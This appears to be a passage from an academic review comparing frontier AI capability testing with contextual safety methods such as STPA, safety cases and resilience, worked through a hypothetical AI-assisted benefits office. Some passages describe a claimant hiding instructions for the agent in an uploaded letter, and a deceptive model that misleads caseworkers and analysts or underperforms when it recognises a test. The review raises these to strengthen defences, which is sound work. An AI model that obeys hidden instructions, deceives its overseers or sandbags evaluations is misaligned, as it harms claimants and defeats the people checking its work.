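In 2024, Leslie, Ashurst, Vallor and 14 colleagues asked who sets the agenda for frontier AI, who controls the means of producing it, and who stands to benefit or suffer. They consider these questions more fundamental than testing models before release, which they say took up much of the attention at the Bletchley summit. They also argue that the ministers' rhetoric did not match the results, which were voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and "light-touch" safety institutes.

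The gap between rhetoric and results fits the view that companies gained from the summit, since they got a good deal of publicity and took on few obligations. It gives less support to the view that companies used fear to get rules that would keep out competitors, because there were hardly any binding rules in 2023. Later laws in Europe and three American states have narrowed the gap.

Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, offer a more ambitious theory. They are interested in the investors and companies who are assembling data centres, chips, money and political influence into what they call a network of power. Debates about AI often work like a magician's misdirection, they argue, because people watch a decoy while the network grows. They describe five decoys:

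- what AI really is, a question that vague definitions keep open while start-ups and academics relabel their work as AI to get funding;
- when the inevitable future will arrive, which makes risky investments look necessary;
- how many jobs AI will disrupt, while firms use it as a pretext for ordinary restructuring;
- how to make AI safe, which can present the companies as the people best placed to prevent the catastrophe they warn of;
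- how to regulate AI, which can favour established companies if they help to write the rules.

Their example of the last is Altman's request to the US Senate in May 2023 for a new agency to license developers. They note that railway owners also found that a law could protect them from newcomers.

Under this theory, many critics of frontier AI are open to the same objection as frontier-risk researchers. Studying biased algorithms or inviting local people to help design a system can also be a decoy, because both tend to assume that the system will go ahead. Vertesi and colleagues say they don't want to belittle this work, and they call biased algorithms and chatbot-assisted suicide reprehensible harms. But moving money from studies of extinction to studies of bias would not satisfy them. They want stronger antitrust enforcement, higher taxes on capital gains, and research into how money, chips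 and data move between companies. Among existing laws, they prefer the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates how dominant firms deal with others.

This theory is a useful corrective, but it is hard to test because a company may be protecting its power whether it fights regulation or asks for it. Vertesi and colleagues rely on examples. It would help to compare whether the largest developers gained market share faster where governments adopted safety rules. Vertesi and colleagues also say that the lasting effects of AI will come from networks of power and not from what a chatbot or "sloppy video generator" can do. The break-ins of autumn 2026 make that contrast look too sharp, since attackers needed both capable models and an industry that had made them cheap.

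If the fears were groundless, the companies' interests would be a natural explanation for why those fears spread. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed how well academics support such fears. They searched two scholarly databases in September 2024, found 188 different articles on AI and existential risk, and kept 81 after reading them. At least two of the three reviewers read each article.

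Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support. Some articles defined dangerous AI as conscious or sentient, and one predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Few discussed the infrastructure AI needs, the power of large technology companies, or politics. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how AI is embedded in society now, because any future will have to develop from present conditions.

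The sample leaves out much of the work that frontier policy is based on. Bareis and colleagues limited it to peer-reviewed articles, although they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Company risk reports and the 2023 papers on dangerous capabilities mostly circulated outside journals, and their claims don't depend on a model being conscious, since a model can find a flaw in a signature scheme without consciousness.

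Their account of the politics is also too simple. They name the investor Marc Andreessen among those who helped to move existential risk to the centre of American policy, but he has publicly attacked such fears and wants AI to develop faster. Investors who expect to profit from AI have argued on both sides. A warning can be both profitable and true, so showing that someone profits from it does not settle whether it is true.

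### The calls to pace the frontier

In 2026 critics had a good opportunity to test the claim about interests, because people inside the companies began asking governments to slow them down. By mid-July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published similar proposals for frontier regulation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives had also signed.

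The statement asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement did not ask for a pause. In September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued for slowing down and proposed a three-part plan for regulation. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

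One reading is that the companies are sincere but caught in a race that none can safely leave on its own. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that racing "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes in the stakes. The same story reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, was leaving Anthropic to avoid contributing to the race. His departure is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because he gave up his job. But it is evidence of his own sincerity rather than the companies', and he said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

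Others saw a commercial motive in the calls for a slowdown. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggested that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) thought the calls might be sincere but would also help the companies by giving them time to deal with backlogs that rapid progress in models had created. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow while preparing to sell shares to the public.

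Whether a speed limit protects the leader depends on how legislators write it. Suppose the leading model scores 100, its nearest rival scores 70, and each gains 10 points a month. If a law held everyone to 5 points a month, the leader would keep its 30-point lead. If the limit applied only to models scoring 100 or more, the rival would reach 100 in three months while the leader reached 115, halving the lead. A company that wanted the first kind of law and resisted the second would give critics much better evidence than the timing of an essay does.

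The companies' actions so far are mixed evidence of how concerned they are. Anthropic did not delay its share sale, which *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) takes as a measure of how concerned Amodei really was. But less than two weeks after the sale, the company announced a pause on new releases. A pause costs the company money, though it would also benefit from one shorter than a regulator might have ordered.

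Amodei had compared monitoring by METR to the supervision of banks. Karpf's main objection, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The employees had also said that companies could not do this alone, so critics and signatories agree more than their quarrel suggests. Amodei proposed principles for legislation in a second essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed on 2 December in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The principles include compulsory risk assessments, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Self-interest can't easily explain why a company would want government-backed inspectors in its offices, unless it expects them to burden its rivals more.

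### The case for looking ahead

Anticipatory ethics tries to identify the ethical problems of a technology early enough to change it. Philosophers who defend it argue that waiting for harm is a poor policy when a technology improves quickly, reaches the public soon after each discovery, could turn out very well or very badly, and is still open to influence. They think AI meets all these conditions. For example, a company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a single software update.

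The defenders' best example comes from AI ethics itself. Researchers warned early that decision-making software would discriminate against minorities, and showed how to reduce the problem. The harm so far has been smaller than a reader of their papers alone might have expected, and defenders give the warnings much of the credit. This is hard to check, because a danger that was averted looks much like one that never existed. But if they are right, critics who work on bias have themselves helped prevent harm by anticipating it, and can hardly object to that approach in principle.

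This defence applies to forecasters who ask what hazards would follow if a model gained a particular ability while society stayed roughly as it is. Predictions that superintelligence will kill everybody, whatever the world is like when it arrives, fall outside it because they ignore the deployment context. Defenders also agree with critics that people who study only the worst outcomes have little to offer in the likelier futures where AI changes society without destroying it.

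They say nobody can settle by reasoning alone whether concern about one harm diverts attention from another. The experiments and the 2023 grants give them some support, but neither shows how an official with a fixed budget would choose between harms.

### The case for a narrow remit

A regulator that tried to cover every harm from AI might do all of it badly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues for starting with the frontier. Few companies work there, so a government can follow what they are doing without hiring thousands of people. New and dangerous abilities are also likely to appear there first, so the state can see what many more people will soon have. Smaller companies also tend to copy the leaders' practices.

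Ball proposes letting developers choose to be supervised by private bodies that the government licenses. In return, people could not sue participating developers when customers misuse their models. He wants the scheme to concentrate on the gravest harms (physical injury and property loss) but would let policymakers add others, such as algorithmic bias.

If bias were added to the remit under Ball's scheme, developers would also need protection from lawsuits under civil rights law. A job applicant rejected by a biased model could then lose the right to sue the developer, in exchange for supervision by a body she had no part in choosing. She might well prefer that bias stay outside the frontier agenda so that she could keep her existing rights. Leaving a harm out of a remit is therefore not always neglect, and critics who want to widen the remit should consider what the people affected would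 have to give up.

The argument works only where someone else has the power and money to deal with the harms the remit leaves out. American civil rights law protects job applicants, at least on paper. The high-risk rules that will cover European hospitals and benefits offices have been delayed. The laws of war cover military targeting, but the main investigator of the Minab strike is the government that carried it out.

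### How separate safety and ethics research are

A division of labour also works better if the people on each side talk to each other. Roytburg and Miller measured how much safety and ethics researchers do this by looking at who writes papers with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 about safety or ethics. The two fields were almost the same size, with 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both.

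Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations are between authors in the same camp. The share is 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher. If authors chose partners without regard to field, about half of collaborations would stay within a camp, so the camps are more separate than chance would explain.

The 83.1% figure probably exaggerates the divide between safety and ethics research. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328, or 51%, had published work that touched on both subjects. The three percentages fit together exactly if every collaboration is within safety, within ethics, or between the two. The calculation therefore seems to have no separate category for authors who work on both, and must have either dropped them or assigned each to one camp. If it dropped them, the 83.1% describes only the roughly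 half of researchers who had published on just one of the subjects.

The 51% figure errs in the other direction because it counts authors as mixed too easily. A single paper with one keyword from each list is enough, so someone who wrote nine papers on controlling AI and one that mentioned fairness would count. The actual degree of separation is somewhere between two closed communities and one field with a range of interests.

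Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between safety and ethics depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. But when they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors, the figure was 52.9%. So most of this dependence would exist in any network with a few very prolific members, and has little to do with hostility between the fields.

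This separation can't show that one field takes money or people from the other, and Roytburg and Miller don't try to settle that dispute. They suggest joint work for the two camps, such as a test that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups of people fairly. A developer then couldn't improve its score with a stricter filter that wrongly blocked more speakers of African American English.

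## Assessment methods that include the setting of use

Roytburg and Miller's joint test would make testers look for more kinds of fault, but only in the model. Many critics of capability testing want assessors to examine the people, rules and organisations around the model too. Their most detailed methods come from safety engineers, who have spent decades studying how aircraft, railways and chemical plants can hurt people even when every part works.

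### Safety as a property of the whole system

In January 2025, 96 experts published the first full International AI Safety Report, which dealt mainly with technical ways to reduce the risks of general-purpose AI. A week later, Roel Dobbe (2025) replied in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that technical terms alone cannot properly describe either AI or safety. Dobbe, who studies AI in public services, energy and healthcare at Delft University of Technology, draws mostly on Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety for software.

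Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and work instructions. The International AI Safety Report's glossary defined a system as one or more models plus components such as interfaces and content filters. Dobbe objects that this leaves out the user. An assessor using that definition will think of improving the filter, but perhaps not of training staff or banning a particular use. The report mentioned system safety, but not in its summary.

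Leveson also distinguishes safety from reliability, which can be a property of a single component. A facial recognition system can be highly reliable and still dangerous if a government uses it to identify members of a persecuted group. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but pilots can still fly safely because they get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. A better score on a model test therefore does not necessarily make anyone safer. The AI-compiled radiology reports, for example, were more accurate but also contained more dangerous errors.

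Leveson also describes a "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge-builder can attempt, but programmers can keep adding features until nobody understands what the software should do. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case. Its developers can't fully explain how it works, and they sell it to other companies to build products on. This separates the people who know the model from those who know the setting where it is used, such as a hospital.

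He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He argues that people can say what "safe" means only for a particular use, and that engineers then work out from that what the model must and must not do. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so in his view nobody can work out its requirements or call it safe.

This is a good argument against certifying a model as safe for everything. It doesn't show that a system built on a general-purpose model must be unsafe, because the hospital that builds the system can specify what it will be used for. Dobbe goes further, saying that general-purpose AI is "in some ways" fundamentally unsafe because greater generality brings it into more complex settings, which have their own hazards. But his practical advice is only that people should build something simpler in many safety-critical settings.

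Using something simpler is sensible wherever it can do the job, but a merely weaker model may not be safer. The weakest agent in Bousetouane's tests failed about half the time even in a well-designed context. Some facts about a model also hold in every setting. A model that can't help to design a pathogen, for example, can't do so for any customer.

### Three layers of evaluation

Researchers at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, had used Leveson's work to criticise capability testing more than a year earlier. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) called capability tests critical but insufficient, and proposed evaluating each risk at three layers, each adding more context.

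| Layer | What evaluators study | For false information | For dangerous biological information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model, its data and its filters | How often the model gets facts wrong | Whether the model produces it |
| Human interaction | People using the system | Whether readers believe the errors | How much difficulty someone has in putting it to harmful use |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the environment | Whether trust in shared media falls | How a biological agent made with it might spread |

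The last column matters for the wider dispute because it applies the framework to one of the main risks on the frontier AI agenda. For the first layer, evaluators can run benchmarks and attack tests on a model alone. They need human participants for the second, and pilots, impact assessments or forecasts for the third. They can work on all three layers at once.

Weidinger and colleagues then collected every relevant evaluation they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most tested the capability layer, and few dealt with human interaction or systemic impact. Three quarters of the evaluations tested text, only four evaluations tested audio, and none tested video. Even the better-covered risks had large gaps. Of 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups, 17% examined links between binary gender and occupation, while few or none covered age, religion or disability. Weidinger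 and colleagues think developers contributed to this pattern by publishing mainly capability tests when they launched models. The collection was not a random sample, and it left out any tests companies had kept private.

Later work points the same way, though it measures different things. Silva and Oduro found hardly any human studies among safety papers up to 2025. In her doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues that standard benchmarks still treat models as isolated predictors. In May 2022 she asked LaMDA, a Google model, several versions of a question about the importance of family. Small changes in wording, such as "unimportant" for "not important", produced different answers. A benchmark with only one wording would have recorded one of these answers as the model's view. LaMDA is very old by 2026 standards, so the result is more useful as a warning about test design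 than as a description of current models.

Other researchers have proposed assessing more than the model and its users. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes assessing a country's vulnerability and resilience to advanced AI, on the grounds that capability tests before release have limited power to predict risk. Safety engineers usually work at the level of the organisation that buys the system, which lies between the individual user and the country.

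### Leveson's hazard analysis

The three layers help evaluators decide where to look, but they don't include a method for finding a particular failure. Leveson developed such a method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and published a handbook on it with John Thomas in 2018. Engineers use it in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) explains how AI developers could use it too.

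The idea behind STPA is that accidents happen when whoever or whatever controls a process fails to keep it within safe limits. This can happen without any part breaking. Analysts go through these steps:

1. **Losses.** Agree on the outcomes that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable.
2. **Hazards.** Identify the states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings, and turn each into a rule that the system must obey.
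3. **Control structure.** Draw who controls what, what orders they give and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.
4. **Unsafe control actions.** For each order, ask whether it could cause a hazard by being absent, by being wrong, by coming at the wrong time or by lasting too long or too short a time.
5. **Loss scenarios.** Work out why a controller might act in that way, and what would prevent it.

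"Hazard" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use. An aircraft flying too close to a storm is a hazard because the people in charge of the aircraft can control how close it flies, whereas the storm itself is part of the surroundings.

According to Mylius, the procedure takes less work than it appears to. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months looked for threats to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and fixing them in time would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This judgement was made in hindsight and concerns service failures, so it is weak evidence of how well STPA would prevent deaths.

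### One benefits office, assessed both ways

In a hypothetical public benefits office that decides 100,000 claims a year, an AI agent built on a frontier model reads each file and drafts a decision. A caseworker then approves, edits or rejects the draft.

Under a capability framework, the developer assesses a model once for all customers. It tests whether the model can help with weapons, hacking and so on, compares the results with its thresholds and adds safeguards. The developer might find, for example, that the model is capable enough in biology to need classifiers and can break into poorly maintained computers.

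The second result matters to the office because a claimant could hide instructions to the agent in an uploaded scan of a letter. If the agent followed them, its hacking skill would help determine whether it spoiled one draft or got into the tax records on a neighbouring server. The office would struggle to assess that skill itself.

But suppose the agent also wrongly drafts a refusal for 2% of all claims, often because it overlooks a medical letter. Tests for catastrophic abilities would not reveal this. An ordinary accuracy test on sample files might, but it would not show what happens to the drafts afterwards.

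STPA analysts would start by identifying possible losses. Three obvious ones are that eligible people go without money, strangers see claimants' records, and the office pays people who are not entitled. One hazard behind the first loss is a refusal that the evidence does not support, so the corresponding rule is that the office must not issue such a refusal.

The analysts next map the control structure. A ministry sets rules and targets for the office's managers, who set quotas for caseworkers, who approve or reject the agent's drafts. Edits, complaints and the results of appeals should go back up this chain. The developer is outside the office but can update the model. The analysts then examine each control action in turn, and two of them might look like this.

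| How the action could be unsafe | A caseworker approves a draft | The office suspends a payment during a check |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | A correct award sits in a queue | Money keeps going to a stolen account |
| It happens when it shouldn't | A refusal goes out despite a medical letter in the file | The wrong person's payment stops |
| Wrong time or order | A refusal goes out before the claimant's deadline for sending evidence | The payment stops before the warning letter arrives |
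| Wrong duration | Not applicable | The suspension continues after the check has cleared the claimant |

The most useful step is the last, in which analysts ask why a competent caseworker would approve a refusal with the medical letter sitting in the file. They might find several reasons:

- A quota of 60 drafts in a seven-and-a-half-hour day leaves seven and a half minutes for each, and some files take twenty minutes to read.
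- The agent's summary doesn't list the documents it ignored.
- Most drafts are right, so caseworkers have stopped expecting mistakes.
- Rejecting a draft takes a supervisor's signature, and approving one doesn't.
- The appeals team never tells caseworkers which refusals it has overturned.

Apart from the agent's original mistake, nothing on this list is a malfunction. Everyone is following the procedure.

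These details can matter more than the agent's error rate. The agent drafts 2,000 wrong refusals a year. If caseworkers have enough time and catch 90% of them, 200 reach claimants. If caseworkers are hurried and catch 30%, 1,400 reach claimants, even though the model and its test score are the same.

The office might not notice. Suppose one in ten of those 1,400 people appeals and wins. A manager who counts successful appeals sees 140 wrong refusals in 100,000 decisions, or 0.14%, when the true figure is 1.4%. STPA analysts look for gaps in feedback like this one because controllers who rely on incomplete feedback will act on a false picture. The office could check a random sample of refusals, send appeal results to caseworkers and make the agent list every document it did not use.

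| Problem | Capability framework | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| The model could help someone make a weapon | Finds | Misses, unless someone lists it as a loss |
| The agent could break into linked records | Finds the skill | Finds the route, if analysts know about the skill |
| Caseworkers approve wrong refusals in a hurry | Misses | Finds |
| Appeal results never reach caseworkers | Misses | Finds |
| How often wrong refusals occur | Misses | Misses, without separate measurements |
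| The benefit rules themselves are unfair | Misses | Misses, unless claimants help to choose the losses |

The critics' question about whose expertise counts also applies to STPA, in the last row, because analysts begin with whatever the stakeholders call unacceptable. If analysts consult only the finance ministry, they could produce an excellent analysis of how to stop overpayments, but in doing so make wrong refusals more common.

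Another weakness, shown in the row on frequency, is that STPA analysts identify scenarios without working out how likely they are. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) proposes that risk estimates combine the usual likelihood and consequences with a score for how well the technology, its operators and the organisation fit together. Scores below 1 lower the risk estimate, and scores above 1, up to the maximum of 2, raise it. The paper tries the idea on a system that warns operators of dangerous hydrogen leaks while a ship is refuelling.

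The score would at least make an assessor record that caseworkers are rushed. But Flehmig and colleagues don't explain how to combine measures of training, trust and safety culture into one number. The maximum of 2 also looks arbitrary, since rushing the caseworkers in the benefits office multiplied the harm by seven.

### Whether the office is ready

A public body can also fail to put a good model into use. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects in a large national school system. One used a model to estimate children's body measurements from photographs and find those who might need a health referral. The other used a model to analyse children's speech and reading for early signs of difficulty.

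Both models were technically promising but stalled between testing and wider use. The team built an early version of the photograph model within two months, then spent more than six months getting approval and access to collect data at more schools. Before the speech model could be used more widely, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, a way to refer children for help, and protection against stigmatising labels.

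Legara and colleagues drew five checks for an institution from this experience: whether the system fits its approvals and daily work, whether it has suitable data, whether qualified people can oversee the results, whether money will last beyond the pilot, and whether the law allows the use and gives people a way to challenge it. The checks can lead to a decision to stop, run only a pilot, or go ahead. The benefits office would do badly on oversight. Legara and colleagues warn about human review that exists only in name.

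Two stalled projects can't show that institutions that pass these checks do better. But the checks are a small burden compared with a year of wrong refusals, and they don't require access to a company's unreleased models.

### Safety cases

People who want to combine contextual methods with frontier testing have mostly turned to safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Researchers began adapting them to frontier AI in earnest around 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

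In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York argue that these researchers adopted the term "safety case" but too little of the method. Many frontier safety cases rely on tests, run around the time of release, that do not find a dangerous ability. Aircraft makers run tests too, but an airliner is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because its test flights succeeded. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to begin before development and continue until the developer retires the system. Moonshot's removal of hacking material from Kimi's training data is the kind of early decision they would include.

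The procedure comes from safety engineering. A developer identifies the events that could cause harm, eliminates those it can, and reduces the likelihood or severity of the rest. It then records the remaining risk, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it. For example, a developer can't remove every fact relevant to weapons from an enormous training data set, but it can train the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, and then train it to reason about its safety rules before answering. The risk owner might have to accept that training on human feedback also makes the model more likely to flatter people.

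British regulators expect companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may stop when the cost of another precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues offer this as a way to handle catastrophes so bad that their severity seems infinite, but it isn't much help in those cases. If the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to even a tiny reduction in its probability, so the company could never stop adding precautions. Someone has to put a finite value on the catastrophe first, or set the limit in some other way.

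Their worked example is a case for the claim that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". It covers two dangers, weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each, it uses evidence from development, deployment and the period afterwards. It therefore applies safety engineers' methods to frontier-risk researchers' concerns, which few people in either field had done in such detail. But the claim isn't about any particular use, and the example covers the model's history in much more detail than its setting. The benefits office couldn't use it to show that caseworkers have time to read the files.

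The benefits office would need its own safety case, and these are harder to write for AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers specify what a conventional control system will do, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it. They add that there may be no agreed right answer to measure against, so assessors often have to compare the AI with whatever came before it. To argue that the agent is no worse than unaided caseworkers, the office would need to know how often those caseworkers were wrong.

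The model's owner may also change it without the customer's agreement, so the office could be using a different model days after finishing its safety case. Lee and colleagues propose updating safety cases continually from tests and monitoring, with outside validators to check them and a registry to store each version. They try their safety-case templates on a government system for evaluating tenders. An office should also require advance notice of updates in its contract.

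Mylius suggests a simpler way to combine the approaches, using each to inform the other. STPA analysts can use capability results to understand what an agent could do if a control failed, and can tell testers which abilities matter in a given place and where a threshold would be useful. In the benefits office, testers would check whether the agent follows instructions hidden in a claimant's letter. Mylius recommends that developers start with one or two people and a single threat, and publish their hazard analysis method in their safety frameworks.

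### Societal resilience

All these methods depend on a responsible operator to carry them out, for example by writing a safety case, so they do not cover criminals who use open models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work whatever a model can do. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and say it must become central. They regard aligning models as only one part of the response to AI.

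Resilience here means a society's ability to withstand harm, limit it and recover. In the earlier formula for expected harm, it mostly lowers the chance that a hazardous act succeeds and the damage if it does. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) contrasted this approach with the usual focus on finding harmful capabilities and controlling access to them. Narayanan and Kapoor developed their version in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that are transformative but "normal".

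These critics still see a use for capability testing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test frequently whether AI agents can do long, open-ended research, partly as an early warning. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents had written.

Resilience depends on where people use AI. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out that when a model fails at a bank, a customer may get an unnecessary fraud alert, but when an AI control system fails at a utility, customers may lose power or water. AI and the electricity grid also depend on each other, because AI helps to manage the grid and data centres need electricity. They worry that as AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails.

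The benefits office has this problem too. It decides about 400 claims each working day. Suppose it discovers a serious fault and switches the agent off for two working weeks. The backlog would reach 1,000 claims if the office had kept enough staff to decide 300 a day by hand, and 3,000 if it had kept enough for only 100 a day. A manager who expects such a backlog may be reluctant to switch the agent off at all. Pendleton and colleagues want operators of critical infrastructure to build in resilience now, before it becomes too expensive to change course.

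The best recent evidence for resilience comes from Britain's cyber security agency, which found that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen in autumn 2026. The case for relying on resilience is weaker when harm spreads quickly and can't be undone. Vaccines and hospital capacity reduce the toll of a pandemic, but many people would die before the vaccines arrived, so even a resilient country would benefit greatly from preventing access to a model that could start one.

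### Objections and how far they have answers

Frontier-risk researchers can object that a general-purpose model has too many settings to analyse before release. The analysis in Google's pilot took five person-months if its two engineers each worked half-time. At that rate, repeating it for 10,000 business customers would take more than 4,000 person-years.

That means the developer can't analyse every customer separately, but each customer needs only one analysis. The developer can analyse what all customers share, such as its filters, monitoring and updates, while a benefits office can analyse its own quotas and appeals. Similar offices can reuse much of each other's work. Mylius also expects language models to take over some of the work, since STPA breaks the analysis into small, well-defined tasks. Dividing the work this way is a good approach to uses that people can foresee. For other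 uses, developers still need capability tests before release and monitoring after it. Dobbe would instead keep general-purpose models out of many safety-critical settings.

Another objection is that developers don't control most of the setting of use. They can restrict tools, ban customers and delay updates, but they can't lower a caseworker's quota. The obvious solution is to make whoever controls each hazard responsible for dealing with it.

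This works less well when the customer is weak, and the school projects show that a public body can lack the staff and procedures to do its share. Dobbe also warns against "moral crumple zones", in which people near an automated system take the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. If the developer knows that its model overlooks scanned letters, it shouldn't rely on a caseworker with seven and a half minutes to catch the mistake. The division of duties therefore needs to be backed by a law or a contract, but the European rules that would impose duties on such an office have been postponed. A developer that has published its model's weights can also no longer do some of its own share, such as banning users.

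A third difficulty, raised within safety engineering, is a bigger problem for the critics than for their opponents. Many critics want assessments to cover systemic harms such as discrimination and the erosion of democracy. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) argue that covering such harms would create intractable practical problems for current safety methods. They would extend those methods from physical to psychological harm and leave other harms to AI ethics. Two of them, Habli and Morgan, also co-wrote the York paper on safety cases. Dobbe is more optimistic and says people have already used system safety to promote fairness, justice and privacy.

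Both seem partly right in the benefits office example. If a claimant is wrongly refused, even through discrimination, analysts can trace the refusal to a caseworker's approval and the reasons for it. But people from one neighbourhood might gradually stop applying because they have heard that the office refuses everyone. No single control action would have caused that, and those people would never appear in the office's files. Finding them would take a survey, which belongs to Weidinger and colleagues' third layer.

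The least well answered objection is that contextual methods have little track record against capable adversaries or AI systems that escape control. Safety engineers built their reputation on preventing accidents, where no adversary is searching for weaknesses. Feakins and colleagues themselves note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, despite attempts to join them. STPA analysts can assume worst-case surroundings, including an attacker, and Mylius has applied the method on paper to an AI agent that might steal its developer's code. Such an exercise can reveal gaps in a company's precautions, but it can't show whether a capable agent would find a gap the analysts had missed.

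A deceptive model would be especially hard to analyse with STPA, because controllers depend on accurate feedback. If the agent can tell when someone is checking its work, it may mislead the caseworkers, the managers and the analysts in the same way. Capability testers have this problem too, since a model that recognises a test can underperform in it. But they can at least try to draw out the hidden ability directly, and STPA analysts would need the testers' results to know how much damage the agent could do.
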